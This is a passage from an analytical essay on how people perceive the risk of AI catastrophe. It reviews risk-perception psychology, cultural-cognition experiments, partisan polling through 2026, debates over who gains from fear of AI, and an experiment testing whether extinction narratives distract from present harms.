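Nuclear power seems to contradict this. In the 1970s many people feared a reactor accident, though very few had experienced one. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein investigated why in studies they described in *Rating the Risks*.

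Researchers asked people to order 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and swimming, from least to most risky. The least risky item got a score of 10, and people scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both rated nuclear power the most dangerous item. Members of a business club put it eighth and experts put it twentieth. The experts were more worried than the other groups about X-rays, surgery and swimming.

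The researchers had technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, while the laypeople's followed them only moderately. The laypeople did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, but they were thinking of a disastrous one. Almost 40% of them expected more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the next year. The study's figure covered only prompt deaths, while some respondents may have included cancers that would appear years later, so the comparison probably exaggerates their error.

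The researchers then asked participants to rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and how much dread it causes. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants found them more familiar and dreaded them less.

Many of the qualities went together. Risks that people took voluntarily, for instance, also tended to seem familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis to find out how many separate dimensions lay behind the nine ratings. In their version, a computer looks for the weighted sum of the ratings that best separates the hazards:

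F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

Each z is a hazard's average rating on one quality, put on a common scale, and each w is that quality's weight. The computer then finds a second sum, unrelated to F, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. Two sums were enough to represent all nine qualities. The researchers rotated these two dimensions to make them easier to interpret, so that each quality counted heavily towards one and little towards the other.

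Researchers have to name the dimensions themselves, because the computer only calculates the weights. Slovic eventually named them "dread risk", for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown risk", for hazards that seem new and impossible to observe. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste score high on both, while bicycles score low.

Researchers call this approach the psychometric method. It mostly compares the average ratings of hazards, which hides disagreement between people. It can show why a group fears reactors more than bicycles, but not why one member fears reactors and another doesn't.

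Other experiments show more directly how feelings can lead people to disregard probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

| What people would pay to avoid | At a 1% chance (median) | At a 99% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
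| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The higher probability made people's offers eighteen times as large for money, but raised them by less than half for the shock. Pleasant outcomes showed a similar pattern. Most people preferred $50 in cash to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1%. The choices were hypothetical, and people might think harder about the odds if they had to pay real money.

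Most theories assume that people estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is and then combine the two. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people also react to what they feel while deciding. Those feelings may not reflect how unlikely an outcome is, because someone facing a 1% chance of an electric shock still pictures a full shock.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when they feel strongly about an outcome, to concentrate on how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He argues that this puts governments under pressure to regulate tiny risks. The reaction to two snipers who killed ten people around Washington, D.C., in October 2002 fits his description. Schools cancelled outdoor sports and drivers crouched behind their cars while they bought petrol. But about five million people lived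 in the area, so each had roughly a one-in-500,000 chance of being killed during the three weeks of shootings.

A vivid cause can make part of a risk seem larger than the whole. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) reports that the wording of insurance policies led people to make choices that violate basic laws of probability. For example, people offered to pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 made a similar error when they gave extinction through loss of control a higher median probability than extinction through AI by any route.

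Slovic replies that laypeople often care about things that death counts leave out. In a death count, a skier who dies on a slope he chose to ski is the same as a child who dies from a neighbour's toxic waste. Many people think the child's death is worse because the child had no choice. They may also reasonably prefer a technology that kills a few people every year to one that might destroy a city. On this view, an expert who says they have misjudged the risk may only be defining risk more narrowly.

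The reply is a convincing defence of people's values, but not of their probability estimates. An objection to involuntary risks cannot explain why people would pay $7 to avoid a small chance of a shock and only $3 more to avoid a nearly certain one. Someone who fears AI because nobody asked her permission has a complaint that holds whatever the probability of catastrophe, but she can still misjudge that probability.

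### The same risk at two prices

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports experiments in which people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. In each round they knew the probability of the loss, which ranged from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%, where the expected loss was four cents. At that probability the bids formed two separate clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than four cents.

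The stakes were tiny, so people who bid zero might simply have thought four cents was not worth the trouble. McClelland and colleagues therefore raised the loss to $40, but the bids still split and stayed split through 50 rounds. Participants could not have learned quickly from experience, since a loss with a 1% chance in each round has about a 60% chance of never occurring in 50 rounds.

An average can hide this pattern completely. If nine people in ten bid nothing and the tenth bids ten times the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss even though nobody's own bid is close to it.

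McClelland and colleagues compare their result to real hazards, which people seem either to dismiss or to worry about too much. Some people may therefore neglect a danger while others are alarmed by it, or the same person may do each at different times. People give no weight to a risk they aren't paying attention to. Once they do pay attention, they respond to how bad it would be and give it too much weight.

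The experiment is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Everyone read the same odds, nobody measured attention, and the people who bid high may have been anxious by temperament. The experiment does weaken Kunreuther and Pauly's rival explanation, that people neglect rare risks because finding out the probability takes effort, since these participants already knew the probability. The zero bids fit better with the idea that people ignore risks below some threshold.

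*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a later experiment with much larger stakes. Many people again offered nothing, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the experiment left the probabilities vague, fewer people offered nothing and the rest offered more. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, and their disagreement may therefore increase public alarm rather than reduce it.

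Surveys that ask people to judge extinction on its own or next to other problems give better evidence about attention. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in 2022 whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and about 63% agreed. In 2024 they asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

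Agreeing with a statement is easier than ranking eight issues, so attention may not explain all of the difference. The rankings also show signs of a split. The standard deviation for extinction was 2.73 places, more than the 2.29 that random ranking would have produced, so many people must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Someone can take a catastrophe seriously and still think that extinction is only slightly worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment about this, and Schubert and colleagues turned it into a survey. They asked people to consider three outcomes:

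- no catastrophe
- a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population
- a catastrophe that immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked no catastrophe best, 80% of people dying second, and everyone dying worst, but people can disagree about which of the two steps is larger. With eight billion people alive, the step from no catastrophe to 80% adds 6.4 billion deaths and the step from 80% to 100% adds 1.6 billion, so the first is larger if only deaths count. Parfit thought the second was larger, because only extinction also prevents every future generation from existing. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives, more than a million times the number of people alive today.

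The researchers described people who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad". To learn why others chose the first step, they changed the scenario for some participants. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
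|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most of the public did not find extinction uniquely bad. More of them did when the victims were zebras, or when the cause was sterility and nobody died directly, which suggests that people usually focus on the immediate suffering. The results held up fairly well across samples, although the sterility effect fell just short of statistical significance in the United States. The last column is based on only 65 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups.

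Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often fail to think about the long-term consequences. But their reminder came close to telling participants why the second step might be larger, by saying that humanity could recover from the smaller disaster and would have no future after the larger one. Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still chose the first step as larger. Some of them may have understood the argument and rejected it, since it is not obvious that people who never exist have lost anything.

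The study therefore shows that the word "extinction" probably adds less to an ordinary person's fear than people who work on existential risk expect. Someone who already pictures billions of deaths may not become much more worried if told that nobody would survive. The study does not show that the public is mistaken.

Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison, but asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within 100 years would be bad. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said yes, and most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad.

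The same surveys cast doubt on Wiener's prediction that the public worries less than experts do. The median American put the chance of extinction from any cause within 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put the chance this century at 15%. Coleman and colleagues compare these figures with a median of 6% among 80 specialists in extinction risk. The public may neglect extinction when it sets priorities, but its probability estimates are close to the experts' or higher.

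People indicated that they gave extinction low priority because it seemed too unlikely, but that may not be the real reason. Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, far above what most people thought the risk was. In the American sample, 71% gave a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk. Yet 63% of the same sample had agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, so at least a third of them contradicted themselves.

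To try to change people's minds, the researchers then asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority, followed by the same question about all of humanity. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other issues than a control group did.

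Another group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most of them learned the method, but their priorities did not change. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the control group. Coleman and colleagues think that priorities may be relatively fixed. It is also possible that people already take the stakes into account and still prefer to help those who are suffering now. In either case, convincing people that the probability is high would not necessarily change their priorities.

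### Predictions for AI

If people mostly neglect rare dangers, those who use AI every day without trouble should worry less than those who have only read about AI. Worry should also fade as years pass without a disaster. Most people would rank an AI catastrophe well below everyday problems and would change their minds only after something had gone badly wrong.

If alarm dominates, an AI catastrophe should frighten people much as a nuclear accident does, because it is new, hard to observe and possibly beyond anyone's control. A vivid story about an engineered virus should raise fear more than an estimate of the overall risk of AI disasters. People told that the risk is 1% should be nearly as afraid as people told that it is 10%.

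The split that McClelland and colleagues found suggests that many people would tell a pollster they are worried about AI catastrophe, but far fewer would bring it up themselves. Some would dismiss the danger altogether, and a committed minority would think about little else. A news story could quickly move people from one group to another, and they could return just as quickly.

Ordinary polls cannot test all of these predictions. Frequent users of AI differ from other people in age, education and enthusiasm for technology, so lower worry among them would not prove that uneventful experience had calmed them. Researchers could instead randomly assign non-users either to use a chatbot for a few months or to go without one, and tell half of each group that the risk was 1% and the other half that it was 10%.

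## Concern as a product of worldviews and interests

The psychometric studies do not explain why two neighbours who read the same newspaper disagree about nuclear reactors. Some scholars think such disagreements depend more on the people judging the hazard than on the hazard itself. One explanation is that people fear whatever threatens the kind of society they want. Another is that companies, charities and campaigners benefit from public alarm or calm and spend money to promote it.

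### How groups choose their dangers

Nobody can worry about every danger at once. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that groups focus on dangers when worrying about them supports the group's own way of life.

Their main example was the American environmental movement. As The New York Review of Books explained in its review of the book, a campaign group has to stay together long enough to achieve something, so it needs a cause that helps hold it together. If the group is small and has no bosses, no salaries and no way to punish members who leave, a vast, hidden danger created by powerful outsiders suits it well, because such a danger gives members a reason to stay and to distrust everyone else. A large organisation with ranks and rules has other ways to keep its members, and can work on dangers that officials know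 how to manage. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book describes the Sierra Club as hierarchical, and Friends of the Earth and the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear plant in New England, as sectarian.

The examples are suggestive, but the fear could have come first. People who already feared nuclear power had good reason to join the Clamshell Alliance. To find out whether values shape fear, researchers need to study a danger that people have no opinion about yet.

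### An experiment with an unfamiliar technology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was such a case in December 2006, when over 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) used it to test a version of the theory that applies to individuals, measuring people's worldviews on two scales. One scale runs from hierarchists, who accept differences of rank and authority, to egalitarians, who want to reduce them. The other runs from individualists, who want people to look after themselves with little interference, to communitarians, who put the needs of the group first.

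Kahan and his co-workers use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to fit their factual beliefs to these values. People more easily believe that behaviour they admire is safe. An individualist who admires free enterprise does not want to hear that an industry is poisoning people, because that would justify restricting it. An egalitarian who already blames industry for inequality finds the same news easy to accept.

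Of the 1,862 people in the experiment, about 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its benefits, such as stain-resistant clothing and new treatments for disease, and one on its risks, such as harm to people who breathe in the particles. Everyone then judged whether the benefits outweighed the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores more favourable to nanotechnology.

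| Worldview | Definition only | Benefits and risks as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The average hardly changed, but the same two paragraphs made some people more favourable and others less. Hierarchical individualists started 0.08 points below egalitarian communitarians and ended 0.24 points above them. Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy, since both communitarian groups became less favourable by the same amount.

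A swing of 0.32 points is only about a tenth of the scale's range. The 350 people who read the extra paragraphs work out to fewer than 90 per worldview, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and make statistical significance easier to reach. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. A journal version appeared in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

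The experiment also weakened the more optimistic theory that people would come to like nanotechnology as they learned about it. Among people who had read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, which learning about nanotechnology would not explain. Something else, such as individualism, probably made people both less worried about risks in general and more likely to learn about nanotechnology.

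In 2011 Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published a study of how people recognise an expert. They showed people extracts from books by invented scientists with impressive academic records. For each scientist, some people read an extract warning of serious danger from climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns, and others read one that played the danger down. People were much more likely to accept the scientist as a knowledgeable expert when his conclusion suited their worldview. People with different worldviews also disagreed about what most scientists believe.

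Beck thought that laypeople depend on experts for their knowledge of invisible hazards. Kahan's study suggests that they have some freedom to choose which experts to depend on. In the case of AI, they can find eminent scientists on either side of the debate about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who fears it, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses it, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

### Worldviews and AI before ChatGPT

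The largest study of cultural values and AI surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT was released (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*). It measured their individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology, then asked whether AI would benefit them and society, whether people should use it and manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

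The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of equations that a computer fits together. In simplified form:

B = a₁V + a₂D + error

S = b₁V + b₂D + b₃B + error

V is a person's values, D is age, education and other background facts, B is the benefit the person expects from AI, and S is support for its use or regulation. Values can affect support directly, through b₁, or indirectly, by changing how much benefit a person expects, through a₁. To see how much values matter, the researchers refitted the model with a₁ and b₁ fixed at zero.

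| Attitude | Variation explained without values | Variation explained with values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 11.0% | 26.2% |
| People should use AI | 46.1% | 47.0% |
| People should manage AI carefully | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| The government should regulate AI | 8.4% | 20.1% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled how much it could explain about support for regulation. It added almost nothing for support for use, because expected benefit already predicted who wanted AI used. Part of the improvement is close to circular, because scepticism was measured partly by whether people agreed that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", and people who agree with that are likely to have doubts about AI. The model also assumes that values cause attitudes, but a model with different assumptions could fit the same data.

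The direction of the effects is a bigger problem for cultural theory. Individualists were more favourable to AI, as expected, but so were egalitarians, who tend to be more suspicious of other technologies. They were even more favourable to AI weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that people may have expected automated systems to weaken unfair hierarchies. That is possible, but if egalitarians can either fear a new technology as a product of big business or welcome it as a challenge to hierarchy, the theory can't predict which they will do.

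In a 2021 survey, conservatives were less keen than liberals on both using AI and having the government regulate it. People can dislike a technology without wanting the state to control it, and a politician who hopes to turn fear of AI into law needs voters who do both. The survey didn't ask about catastrophe, and few respondents are likely to have had a settled view of it at the time.

### The left–right split on extinction

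Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose among American liberals but barely changed among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share who were concerned went from 42% to 61% among liberals and from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Attitudes to AI in general have moved further. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, a much milder worry than extinction. Since 2023 that share has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 percentage points among conservative Republicans. It has barely changed among moderates in both parties.

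Other surveys find gaps of very different sizes between left and right. In *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI's development. Politico asked 2,064 adults in mid-September how likely AI is to destroy humanity, and Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by 2024 vote. In the table, "left" and "right" mean liberals and conservatives, the two parties' supporters or the two sides' voters, depending on the survey.

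| 2026 survey | Answer | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, October | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| YouGov, September | AI risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| YouGov, September | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| Blaze Media, September | Pause AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Blaze Media, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
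| Blaze Media, September | At least a significant risk | 43% | 34% | 9 |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Blaze Media, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |

In Politico's poll, the gap between the parties shrinks as the belief becomes more extreme, and it disappears among people who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* concludes that the parties hardly differ, which is true of the most convinced but less true of everyone else. Politics may sway people who are unsure more than people who have made up their minds. If each party had about 800 respondents, sampling error alone could hide a difference of nearly four points between the parties' shares of people with this most extreme belief.

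One survey points the other way. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports a poll of 1,004 registered voters that ended on 2 March 2026. In the poll, 52% of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and very conservative voters (63%) and Republicans (58%) were among the most worried. Conservatives may dislike the thought of machines in charge more than they expect extinction, or many people may have changed their minds between March and September. The subgroups in the poll are also small, so chance may have played a part.

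Fixed worldviews cannot explain why liberals moved so far in three years. People's basic values seldom change that fast, so something must have changed what AI means to them. Party leaders are an obvious possible cause, since Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. Pew's yearly figures partly fit this explanation. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI stayed at 46% in 2023 and 2024, then rose to 51% and then 56% after Trump returned to office. But the share of Republicans had already fallen from 59% to 55% by 2024, while a Democrat was president.

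The parties still agree on some points. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the poll by the Associated Press and NORC wanted the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Few Americans thought either party would handle AI better than the other.

### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

Critics of the AI industry ask who benefits when people believe in an AI catastrophe. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* in 2023 that AI was already causing harm through wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance and fake pornography, and that talk of human extinction distracted from these harms. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that people who promise an AI paradise and people who predict an AI apocalypse both assume the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which is what its makers want customers and investors to think.

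OpenAI got a great deal of publicity in February 2019 when it announced that it would hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the full version that November. But warnings also carry risks for the companies that make them. About eight in ten Americans now say it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a company that only wanted to impress its customers would have safer ways to do so than frightening voters.

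The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different charge, that fear of catastrophe protects companies that are already large. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the letter exaggerated what AI could do and helped the companies it sought to restrain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that rules limiting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

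A large AI company might support a safety law solely because it would burden smaller competitors more. If the law required every developer to spend $10 million on tests, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend a thousandth of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

The companies' conduct only partly fits the claim that self-interest drives their support for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license the most capable models, but a year later OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Perhaps the companies wanted only rules that they could help to write. But if critics count both support for regulation and opposition to it as self-interest, nothing the companies do could prove them wrong.

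Some critics make this charge against rich countries as well as companies. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* claims that wealthy parties in the global North use the fear of extinction to attract investment while ignoring people who are suffering now. Its examples of present harm include political misinformation in Kenya.

The AI safety community has interests of its own. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student can read about extinction on a forum, get career advice from people who worry about it, win a prize for an essay on it and then take a job researching it. Much of the community's funding has come from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving,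 whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

A community that recruits, trains and pays its own experts may become too confident in its shared beliefs, much like the sects Douglas and Wildavsky described. Unlike those sects, which kept their distance from big business and government, the AI safety community has worked closely with the companies it worries about. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Scholars of bias and surveillance also have their own conferences, funders and careers, so they may become overconfident in the same way.

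A person's motive for making a claim does not settle whether it is true. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", and a *Washington Post* article in which critics compared the movement to a religion. It argues instead that the worse an outcome would be, the lower the probability at which people should start to take it seriously. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the risk because of who talks about it. But the paper doesn't specify how low that probability should be, and a threshold near zero would mean taking every imaginable disaster seriously.

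### Money against alarm

People who fear an AI catastrophe make the reverse accusation, that the industry pays to keep the public and politicians calm. The best evidence is the industry's spending on elections. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation in the United States, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political funds.

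The industry's money supports both sides. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an American group that supports AI safeguards. The company's opponents attribute this to self-interest too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Left-wing critics of the industry had been making a similar accusation for two years.

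Whether an AI company benefits from strict rules depends on its business. A company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals may gain from them, while one that gives its models away, or an investor in hundreds of start-ups, may lose. Knowing that "the industry" has an interest is therefore not enough to predict whether it will spend money supporting strict rules or opposing them.

If this spending is meant to reassure the public, it has had little visible success, since 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But political funds can succeed without changing public opinion if enough legislators believe that supporting a safety bill will bring them a well-funded opponent.

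### Testing the distraction claim

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test than claims about motives. A House of Lords committee raised a similar concern, warning that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophic risks. *WHO and artificial intelligence* describes sustained criticism that dramatic stories about AI distract from present harms.

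Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

The researchers assigned people to four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks from AI, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

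Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating, with the adjusted P value in brackets. This value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would look true by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

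| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
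| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. For immediate harms, six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one is statistically significant.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed significance. It is about 5% of the scale's range, so even a real effect of that size would be modest, and it did not recur in June. The June result allows a rough check. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 corresponds to an effect 0.76 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.11 / 0.76 ≈ 0.145. The 95% range is then

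0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.145 ≈ −0.17 to +0.39

The June experiment therefore makes a drop as large as May's unlikely, at least among Americans. But half of the May sample was British, and each person in May rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, while each person in June rated all the statements.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. But they rated the impact of both kinds of harm similarly, even though existential harms could end humanity. This makes it doubtful that the impact question measured what it was supposed to, and the only sign of distraction appeared on that question.

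The results also count against Elke Weber's idea of a finite pool of worry, at least over a few minutes, because people who became more afraid of one danger did not generally become less afraid of the other. In AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

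### Newsrooms, budgets and legislatures

Reading five headlines once is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. By 2024, the participants who read no headlines had also had a year to hear about the 2023 extinction statement. If that news had distracted people, it would have affected all four groups alike, and the experiment would not have detected the effect.

A person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but editors, foundations and legislative committees have to choose which issue gets their limited space, money or time. Bender and Hanna's complaint is largely about these choices, and it could be right even if no reader became less worried about bias.

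Institutions sometimes choose between addressing harms such as bias and addressing large-scale risks. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government presented the change as a turn towards crime and national security, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers both discrimination and large-scale risks from the most powerful models.

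Researchers could test the institutional version of the claim by counting news stories, research grants and parliamentary hearings on each kind of harm before and after May 2023. They would also need to estimate what would have happened without the extinction statement, because ChatGPT had drawn attention to every kind of AI risk six months earlier. Slower growth in coverage of bias than in coverage of extinction would not by itself prove distraction, because coverage of bias might not have grown at all without the alarm about extinction.

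## What surveys show the public believes about AI catastrophe

People who argue over who profits from fear of AI assume that the public is afraid. In polls since early 2023, the share of Americans who give a worried answer has ranged from about one in six to nearly three in four. Much of that range comes from how pollsters phrased the question.

### One question since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By December 2024 the share had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) recorded 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

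A drop of ten points is too large to blame on sampling error, but the six-point rise in 2025 is a closer call. The June sample of 1,112 people had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March sample was similar, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

and the rise only just exceeds it. Concern probably kept rising. By September 2026 YouGov found it far above its 2023 level among liberals and almost unchanged among conservatives, so unless moderates had become much calmer, it had risen nationally too.

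Laboratory research on rare events suggests that worry should fade as years pass without a disaster. Worry about AI did fade until the end of 2024, but then it returned. The same research suggests that frequent AI users should worry less than other people, but YouGov found the opposite in April 2023. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But ChatGPT was less than five months old, so even its most frequent users had little experience of using it without a disaster. People who followed news about AI were also probably more likely to try it and to hear the warnings.

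General unease about AI has followed a different course. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. From 2023 to 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

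### How the wording changes the answer

Other pollsters have asked about similar fears in different words. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) lists the answers to a Politico question about how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about threats to human survival. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* that listed extinction alongside milder dangers. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of registered voters.

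Two surveys asked slightly different questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked what would happen without safeguards, and YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked about technology in general. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports on a survey in Russia by the pollster Russian Field and the science website Naked Science, which asked about loss of human control over AI.

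The table puts the pollsters' own words in quotation marks where they are known.

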